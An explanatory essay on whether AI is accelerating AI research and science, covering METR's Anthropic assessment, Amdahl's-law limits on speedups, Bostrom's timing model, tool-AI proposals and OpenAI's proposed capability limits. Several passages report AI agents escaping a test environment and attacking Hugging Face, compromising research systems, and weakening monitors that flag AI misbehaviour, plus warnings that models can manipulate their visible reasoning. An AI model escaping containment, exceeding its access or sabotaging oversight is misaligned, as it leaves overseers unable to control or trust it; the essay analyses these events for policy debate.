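The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate has much the same weakness as OpenAI's success rates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, so the trend could easily flatten.

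METR also investigated Anthropic, with access to confidential data and staff. It estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to avoid helping other developers.

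Researchers must have sped up by much more than 1.9 times to produce this result, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. Models improve through better training methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). If both matter equally, then

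speed of research = √(L × C)

With C unchanged, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about 12 times, far above the 1.7 times implied by OpenAI's survey.

In a comment written after the METR report, the blogger nostalgebraist explains Anthropic's acceleration differently. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it was later to adopt the same technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*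 (April 2026) supports part of this argument, since it found that reasoning models had driven an acceleration on three of four measures. METR's investigators had the advantage of seeing data that nostalgebraist didn't, but their reasons for crediting AI are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

If METR is right, AI progress has doubled without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that this rules out the most pessimistic views of the self-improvement loop. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but he only moderately changed his estimate of how likely progress is to keep accelerating after that. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

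#### Google DeepMind

Much less is publicly known about automation at Google DeepMind. In 2025, the company said that AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AI did improve AI in this case, but the gain was small and engineers had chosen the calculation. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether a self-improvement loop could work without people in it. He needs such a loop less than Altman does, because DeepMind can also pursue science through specialised models such as AlphaFold.

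### OpenAI's warning and the training pause

OpenAI is working towards a system it doesn't yet know how to make safe. In the announcement that celebrated the research intern, it said it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with AI that remains aligned. It can't assume that safety research will keep up, and more capable systems may be harder to monitor. OpenAI also said that its reasons for automating research didn't mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

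Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the same day. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. One of OpenAI's main safety methods is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki warned that this method was becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete complex tasks without writing any.

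He still thinks the need to build defences against dangerous AI is a strong reason to keep training smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this argument circular. It isn't entirely circular, because a model could help find security flaws or test other models without being trusted to design its own successor. But this approach works only if people can check the defensive research, which gets harder as the models improve.

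OpenAI had already had a serious failure of control in July 2026, when a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research systems. On July 20, it shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used in training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued, and most Astra-class experiments between July 20 and August 6 tested the new safeguards.

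On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had found other uses for the chips, so restricting one model did very little to slow OpenAI's research as a whole.

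The agents can also affect the safeguards meant to control them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened systems for flagging bad behaviour by AI. An automated researcher would have many more opportunities to do this, because OpenAI also wants it to work on alignment and monitoring. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He is chief science officer of Anthropic, which is automating its own research at least as quickly as OpenAI.

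## The claim that AI will fit decades of science into a few years

OpenAI wants to automate research because it expects this to speed up every field of science. Estimates from its leaders and Hassabis range from five times to a thousand times the normal pace.

### Five times, ten times or a thousand times faster

The lowest figure comes from Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team and has since left the company. OpenAI's announcement of a December 2025 event, *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), states the team's ambition to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5". Weil repeated the idea at a Cisco conference in February 2026, saying if it worked, people would be in 2030 "with the technology and the science of 2050".

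As evidence, Weil pointed to the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 had helped to solve. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* that Tao had called these problems the "lowest hanging fruit". AI has since solved much harder problems in mathematics, but Weil was talking about all of science.

In August 2025 Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the change from AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution "and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). In his 2026 talk at Stanford he dropped the "maybe". He said the change would take a decade instead of a century and that even this was "probably an underestimate", McDowell reports. He also complained that economists were sceptical and kept asking where the gains were in GDP.

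Their question is reasonable. Income per person in Britain roughly doubled in the century after 1760. A gain ten times as large would multiply income by 11, which would require growth of about 27% a year if it happened in a decade. China grew roughly 9% a year during its long boom. Hassabis may not mean income, but he hasn't said what else would be ten times bigger, so his forecast is harder to test than Weil's.

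The highest figure is Altman's, though he was less definite than some reports suggest. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that he said, on a podcast released on December 6, 2026, that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. But in an edited Chinese transcript from 凤凰网, an interviewer brings up the thousand years, asking how society would cope if that much invention arrived in one year. Altman answers that nobody has good intuitions about models much smarter than people. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as asking, "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else", which sounds more like uncertainty than a forecast.

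Altman also named two limits. One is computing power, because he imagines teams of up to 10,000 agents working on each hard problem. The other is that institutions may not absorb discoveries as fast as machines make them. He expects significant progress in biology and medicine in 2027, but said it was hard to tell how much the need for physical experiments would slow research, and that experts disagreed widely about this.

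### Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up

Nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind has explained in any detail why AI should speed up science by a particular factor. Dario Amodei, the head of their rival Anthropic, makes the fullest argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace.

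The five to ten years begin only once he thinks "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It could plan experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out. He compares it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei then asks what would hold such a country back. An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. He lists five things that could:

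1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. **Data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of clever theories, but their accelerators don't produce enough data to choose between them.
3. **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb forecaster could see only slightly further ahead than people can now.
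4. **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
5. **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

He expects all but the last to loosen over time. For instance, AI could design better instruments or find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires animal experiments.

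His case for a tenfold gain starts from the view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If a lack of talent is holding back such discoveries, then much more talent should produce them much faster.

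The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists didn't work out what the system was for until the mid-2000s, when they had sequenced enough viruses to see that bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA. A genius in 1987 wouldn't have had those sequences, so some of the 25 years was spent waiting for data, the second item on Amodei's own list. A smarter researcher might still have saved several years at the end.

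Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one. These positions are consistent if some of the work takes a fixed amount of time, even though both can mean going a hundred times faster. Suppose that building equipment and running unavoidable experiments takes four years however clever the AI is, and everything else goes 200 times as fast. Then 1,000 years of progress takes 4 + 1,000/200 = 9 years, but 100 years still takes 4 + 100/200 = 4.5 years. Even the bottom of the range attributed to Altman is faster than Amodei thinks biology can progress.

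He doesn't think drug trials undermine the forecast. He argues that many are slow only because the drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug can be shown to work with fewer patients. That helps with fast-acting treatments, but much less with drugs meant to prevent disease.

### Why the slow steps set the limit

A simple formula shows how much difference the slow steps make. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the argument behind it in 1967, to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The project then takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole speeds up by

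1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does its share instantly, p/s disappears and the limit is 1/(1 − p). The table gives the overall speed-up for different values.

| Share of the work AI can speed up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

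Weil's fivefold gain therefore needs AI to speed up at least 80% of the work, even if the AI is infinitely fast. Amodei's tenfold gain needs 90%, a hundredfold gain needs 99%, and a thousandfold gain needs 99.9%.

At the higher figures, there would be very little time for anything physical. A project that now takes ten years would have to finish in about five weeks if it went a hundred times faster, including every experiment, delivery and meeting, and in less than four days if it went a thousand times faster. Many human cells grown in a laboratory divide about once a day, so they would divide only three or four times during the thousandfold project.

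The share p varies widely between fields. It is close to 100% in pure mathematics, where an AI can find a proof and have a computer check it. For a typical new drug, it is less than half if AI speeds up only the work before trials, so the overall pace can't double. A single number for all of science is therefore misleading, and the successes of 2026 came mostly from mathematics, where the formula allows the largest speedup.

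### Can AI shrink the slow part?

The formula assumes that scientists keep doing the same work in the same order. AI might change the work itself, which is the best argument against a pessimistic reading of the table.

AI could reduce the number of experiments needed. If experiments that AI can't speed up take half of a project's time, AI can at most double the project's speed. If better predictions made four in five of those experiments unnecessary, the rest would take 10% of the original time, and the project could go up to ten times as fast. AlphaFold did something like this for biologists who needed only a rough picture of a protein. But better predictions usually need data from earlier experiments, so AI can eliminate the most experiments where scientists have already done a great many.

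Laboratories could also run experiments at the same time. If one of 1,000 materials has the property you want and each test takes a month, finding it by testing them one by one would take about 42 years on average. With enough equipment, testing them all at once would take a month. Amodei relies on this when he says that massive parallel work could make up for slow experiments, and DeepMind's planned materials laboratory uses the same idea.

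Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when researchers need the results of one to plan the next. If a project needs ten such rounds of a month each, it takes ten months however many laboratories join in. AI could shorten the project only by reducing the number of rounds or by planning for several possible results in advance.

Moving money between tasks can also speed up research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) models a laboratory with a fixed budget. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the laboratory can spend the savings on the others. Suppose AI does everything except tasks that used to take up a tenth of the budget. Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of tenfold, but the laboratory now has ten times as much to spend on each remaining task. If the extra money makes those tasks go ten times as fast, the total speedup is a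 hundredfold.

In his main example, Jones assumes that people account for two-thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the rest. Infinitely capable machines could then make research ten times as fast by taking over slightly more than half of what human researchers do. If they took over 90%, research could become at most 225 times as fast. These results are much more encouraging than Amdahl's.

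However, they depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that microscopes, particle accelerators and all other equipment become infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the non-labour spending goes on things that AI can't improve, the limit with 90% automation falls from 225 to about 18. Jones warns that such equipment would make the highest figures harder to reach. The second is that spending more makes research faster. A laboratory can buy more microscopes, but a study of ageing in mice still has to wait for the mice to age.

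Jones also shows why AI that is extremely good at some tasks might not speed up research much. If machines became infinitely good at only the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, it would go 1.44 times as fast. Jones, an economist, would need a lifetime to invert a large table of data by hand. His computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

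In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how much of a bottleneck a weak contributor is to a research team, across hundreds of fields. In the typical field, the effect was about as strong as in Amdahl's formula. They studied teams of people, so the result may not carry over to AI, but it gives some reason to take the formula seriously.

### Ideas that take more and more researchers

Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that scientific progress was getting harder, but the arithmetic so far is based on the next 25 years of science being no harder than the last 25. They divided the rate of progress in several areas by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same steady pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, each researcher's contribution to growth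 had halved about every 13 years.

Part of this decline comes from measuring progress in percentages. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many. But people mostly experience economic growth in percentages too, and the forecasts about AI depend on that growth continuing.

If the decline happens because researchers find the easier ideas first, making 25 years of progress in five would also bring 25 years of decline. At the rate that Bloom and colleagues found, research would become 3.8 times as hard (2 to the power of 25/13). By the end of the five years, the world would need about 19 times today's research effort to keep up five times the normal pace. The same calculation gives more than 2,000 times today's effort for 100 years of progress in ten, the upper end of Amodei's forecast.

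The millions of fast AI copies Amodei describes would do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions of people, though they would still need laboratories. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so the extra effort might be enough for Weil's forecast. It would fall well short of 2,000 times the current effort unless one genius can do the work of a great many ordinary researchers, which is roughly what Amodei believes about the most important discoveries.

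### What AI has done to research so far

Scientists were using AI long before ChatGPT, so there is plenty of evidence about its effects, though mostly from older and weaker tools. The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025.

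The team trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI. It picked out 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Young scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.4 years sooner.

This doesn't mean that AI makes science three times as fast, because ambitious scientists at rich universities may have adopted it sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a commentary on the study, stresses that these associations don't prove cause. Paper counts are also a poor measure of scientific progress.

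Hao and colleagues also found that AI research covers a narrower range of topics. They mapped papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured how widely samples of papers spread out. The AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than the others, and they were less spread out in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists following up AI papers also engaged with one another's work 22% less. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data. The popularity of a topic and the priorities of funders explained almost none of it.

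The abstract describes AI as shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. This claim goes further than the evidence, which compares AI papers with other papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so AI can't have narrowed science as a whole by much. The finding is better read as a warning that science may narrow if most research comes to rely on the same tools. The studies of AlphaFold disagree about whether it has narrowed research.

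Chatbots may affect research differently. Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) studied preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review. Scientists who appeared to have started writing with language models later posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. They also cited a wider range of work. But polished writing stopped being a sign of good research, so editors have more papers to assess and can't rely on the writing to judge their quality.

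### Could AI slow science down?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton University, think the extra papers could do harm. *Could AI slow science?* starts from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially for decades but breakthroughs, by several measures, haven't kept up. If a shortage of papers isn't what holds science back, AI that writes papers won't help, and it may slow science by taking up reviewers' and readers' time.

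They also expect more errors. AI tools are easy to use badly, and one frequent mistake is leakage, in which information about the answers gets into the data that a model learns from. For example, a model that predicts who will develop high blood pressure will seem more accurate than it is if its data include who already takes pills for it. In an earlier review, Kapoor and Narayanan found that such errors affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, so few have a reason to slow down and check.

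The argument has persuaded some people who are sympathetic to AI. In The Transmitter's *From bench to bot*, a columnist who had been advising neuroscientists on how to write with AI admitted that Kapoor and Narayanan had put into words a doubt about whether even careful use was safe.

A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post about the essay, called the essay's introduction and framing misleading. The criticism has some merit. The essay opens with forecasts of a cure for cancer and a century of progress in a decade. Those forecasts are about AI that could run research by itself, but the essay then argues mainly about tools that help people do what they already do. Evidence that today's tools produce too many papers doesn't show that a future system couldn't make discoveries.

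Events in mathematics since the essay came out support both sides. In 2026 AI produced breakthroughs as well as papers, and software could check many of the proofs, which avoids much of the problem with errors. But OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts at once, and that many would be much harder to sort through in fields without a proof checker.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Blekhman compares AI with earlier computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers. If AI follows that pattern, laboratories will need years to change how they work before the gains appear, and Weil's five years will probably be too short. Altman now takes a similar view of how slowly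 businesses change.

Blekhman also quotes Hassabis's description of AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Multiplying the five years a student might spend on one protein structure by the 200 million structures AlphaFold predicted gives that figure. But nobody would have paid for most of those experiments, and a predicted structure is worth less than a measured one. Economists also need careful statistics to find AlphaFold's effects, which would be obvious if it had moved biology forward by a billion years.

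### The Genesis Mission and OpenAI's atlas

The US government's Genesis Mission has the much lower target of doubling research productivity within a decade. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect AI with the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their scientific data.

Doubling productivity in ten years means improving it by about 7% a year. By Amdahl's formula, AI could achieve this by making half of the work instantaneous, or by greatly speeding up slightly more than half. The target is more ambitious if research is getting harder. If each researcher's contribution kept halving every 13 years, it would fall by about 40% over the decade, so doubling it would mean reaching 3.4 times the level expected on that trend. Success will also depend on how the government measures productivity. If it counts papers, the target will be easy to meet,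 for the reasons that Kapoor and Narayanan give.

When OpenAI announced its support for the mission, it wrote that AI can help "compress decades of scientific progress into years". It promised about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding agent, or about $2,000 each. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than that on agents in a single day. Participating researchers can also get up to $10 million worth of other model use for $2.5 million. Altman says computing power is the main limit on AI-assisted science. If he is right, these researchers will reach that limit quickly.

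The most useful part of OpenAI's plan may be the "Atlas of the Machine-Accessible Frontier", the companion to its superconductor campaign. Researchers would sort the problems that AI can already help solve from those that need new experiments, and so in effect estimate p for different fields. All these forecasts depend on p, but the forecasters have mostly left it out.

Some problems will be hard to sort. A conjecture in number theory clearly belongs on the first list and a room-temperature superconductor on the second. But baricitinib for Covid-19 belongs on both, because software suggested it from existing papers and doctors then had to confirm it in trials. An atlas that counted baricitinib as solved without new experiments would make science look far easier to speed up than it is. To be convincing, the atlas would have to separate proposing an answer from confirming it, and include the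 problems AI failed to solve as well as those it solved. OpenAI hasn't said how it will handle either point.

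## Whether the promised benefits require AGI or justify its risks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind argue that AGI's benefits are large enough to justify going ahead with care, though they don't claim it will be safe. In May 2023 Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it treats the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, as "potentially catastrophic", and that nobody should deploy such a system without being able to control it. The same post promised faster drug development. OpenAI's *AI policy window* also mentions new medicines alongside a call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

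### The cost of delay

The companies haven't quantified this trade-off, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the dangers, has. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, which he thinks is a better comparison than the common one to Russian roulette.

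His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would find treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

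(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. Almost everyone's life would be cut short, and the average lifespan stays high only because of a small chance of enormously long lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models account for this reluctance.

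The 97% also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would fall to 33%. If it added five years, the limit would be 11%. None of the AI-designed drugs in trials comes close to stopping ageing, so no medical evidence yet supports the 1,400 years.

Developers can also delay AGI. Safety research may lower the risk in the meantime, but people will go on dying of other causes. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the best delay is less than ten years, and often much shorter. He favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reason is that researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to study.

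Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, but the actual rate is about 1 in 130, because most people now alive are decades from death. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile in the model only when it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. At the actual death rate, about 0.6 points would be enough.

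The advice to pause just before deployment also depends on the assumption that the danger begins at launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company before OpenAI had released the model. A developer that hurries to build AGI and then studies it carefully could still lose control of it while studying it.

Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and in 2003 Bostrom showed that someone who gives those generations full weight could accept very long delays for a small gain in safety. In a forum discussion of the new paper, one commenter predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for speed, although the calculation leaves out too much to guide policy. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied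 that the paper's view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, but may be part of a more plausible one.

The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but a company launching superintelligence would decide for everyone. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. Someone old or very ill has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one.

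He also considers a case in which the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as a ten-year delay does now. Treatments that slow the decline this much could come from specialised AI, or from research without AI. The argument for hurrying to build AGI weakens the more medicine can achieve with safer tools.

### The case for tools

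Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that society can have most of the benefits without AGI. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he describes AGI as a combination of three properties: high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is extremely good at its task but is neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre thinks a system strong in all three would be very hard to control because it could replace people and resist correction. He wants governments to prevent that combination with caps on computing power and strict legal liability, and to encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

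Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, favors AI that is general but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part of the system would produce theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

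The probability of an answer is an average over the theories:

P(answer) = sum of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose researchers ask an AI system how likely a new molecule is to damage the liver. One theory has a 90% chance of being right and implies a 2% risk of damage. A rival theory has a 10% chance and implies a 60% risk. The overall risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%. A system that used only the more probable theory would answer 2%. The researchers could then ask which experiment would best distinguish the two theories, and run it themselves.

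Bengio would also use such a system to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. But in 2025 this was a research plan, and Bengio and his colleagues had no Scientist AI to compare with GPT or Gemini.

### What kind of AI produced the results

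The record so far gives Aguirre and Bengio some support, particularly in medicine.

| Result | Kind of AI | How far the AI acted by itself |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein structures | Specialised | Returned a prediction for each sequence |
| Better breast screening in Sweden | Specialised | Marked scans for radiologists, who decided |
| Rentosertib, now in Phase 3 | Specialised | Proposed a target and molecules to scientists |
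| Small proteins designed with GPT-6.2 | General, with specialised help | Wrote and ran code, and a laboratory tested the designs |
| DeepMind's co-scientist hypotheses | General | Generated and ranked ideas, which people tested |
| Navier–Stokes proof | General | About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours |

The medical results closest to reaching patients came from specialised systems, and people made all the important decisions. General-purpose agents did best in mathematics, which needs no access to laboratories, bank accounts or the internet. A developer could in principle let agents work on a theorem on an isolated computer and take out only the finished proof, although the July escape shows that isolating the computer is harder than it sounds.

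But specialised models need plenty of data and a clear way to score an answer, and researchers choosing which protein to target in Alzheimer's disease have neither. They have to draw on genetics, brain scans, failed trials and thousands of papers, so a system that helps them choose probably has to be fairly general. It doesn't obviously have to be autonomous, because a system that only suggested targets and gave its reasons would still be useful.

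The argument for autonomy is mainly the amount of work. Altman imagines thousands of agents on each hard problem, too many for people to direct step by step. If scientists had to plan and check every step, they would limit the pace of research. That matters most in fields where computers can do nearly all the work. In drug development, trials in patients already determine much of the pace, so waiting for a scientist's approval would add relatively little delay.

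Specialised tools can be dangerous too. A biology model that helps to design a vaccine might also help someone to design a pathogen, and it can't refuse a harmful request as a well-trained agent might. Building tools instead of autonomous agents reduces the danger that people lose control of AI, but does much less to prevent misuse.

### Keeping a general model to a tool's role

A general-purpose model becomes an agent as soon as someone connects it to tools and feeds back the results. A user could turn Bengio's system into an agent in the same way, by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out, and asking again. Building this loop takes little programming, so whether a model stays a tool depends on the people who run it.

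The companies have strong reasons to build the loop. If one sells only answers, it has to compete with others that sell finished work. By August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were already running more agent workdays than human workdays. The company's target for 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which by definition requires autonomy.

People can keep some control by approving each action, but this becomes impractical when there are too many actions to review. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations exchanged almost five million messages. At ten seconds a message, one person working normal hours would need about seven years to read them. OpenAI would have to rely on other AI systems for most of the checking, and in October it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened AI systems that do such checking.

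According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a failure might lead to "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control. A program that predicts protein structures could not do this.

### The limits that OpenAI proposes

The companies now accept that there should be some limits. In July 2026 Hassabis published a proposal for regulating the most advanced AI, and Altman publicly praised it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all set out similar views within five weeks. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,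 2026).

Altman and Brockman went further on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

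Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, but Altman and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki himself says that one of OpenAI's main ways of monitoring is becoming less reliable, so a strict reading of that test could put the first limit quite close.

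OpenAI argues that developers must share the same rules, because otherwise careful ones fall behind careless ones. By its own account, it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Constantin quotes it as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company can also use this argument to put off restraining itself until every rival agrees.

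#### What the limits would measure

Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity to measure capability. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that later training mainly puts that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands.

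Developers can make a model much more useful without lowering its perplexity, for example by training it to reason for longer. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this in models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov stresses that the result may not carry over, but if it holds for OpenAI's models, a limit on how far developers may lower perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because developers would put more effort into the methods it doesn't cover.

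Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development can backfire. If developers stop training larger models but keep improving their chips and methods, capabilities may jump when the pause ends, giving people no time to get used to the steps in between. Work could also move to countries or military programmes with fewer safeguards.

#### What a cap would cost science

A cap on general-purpose models needn't affect AlphaFold or Isomorphic's drug-design engine, since neither has to predict text well. The loss from capping general-purpose models would vary by field. Suppose a cap left AI able to do its share of research ten times as fast as people instead of a hundred times. If AI can speed up half the work of developing a drug, Amdahl's formula gives an overall speedup of 1.8 times with the cap and 2.0 times without it. If AI can speed up 99% of the work in mathematics, the speedup is about nine times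 with the cap and 50 times without it, so mathematicians would lose much more than patients.

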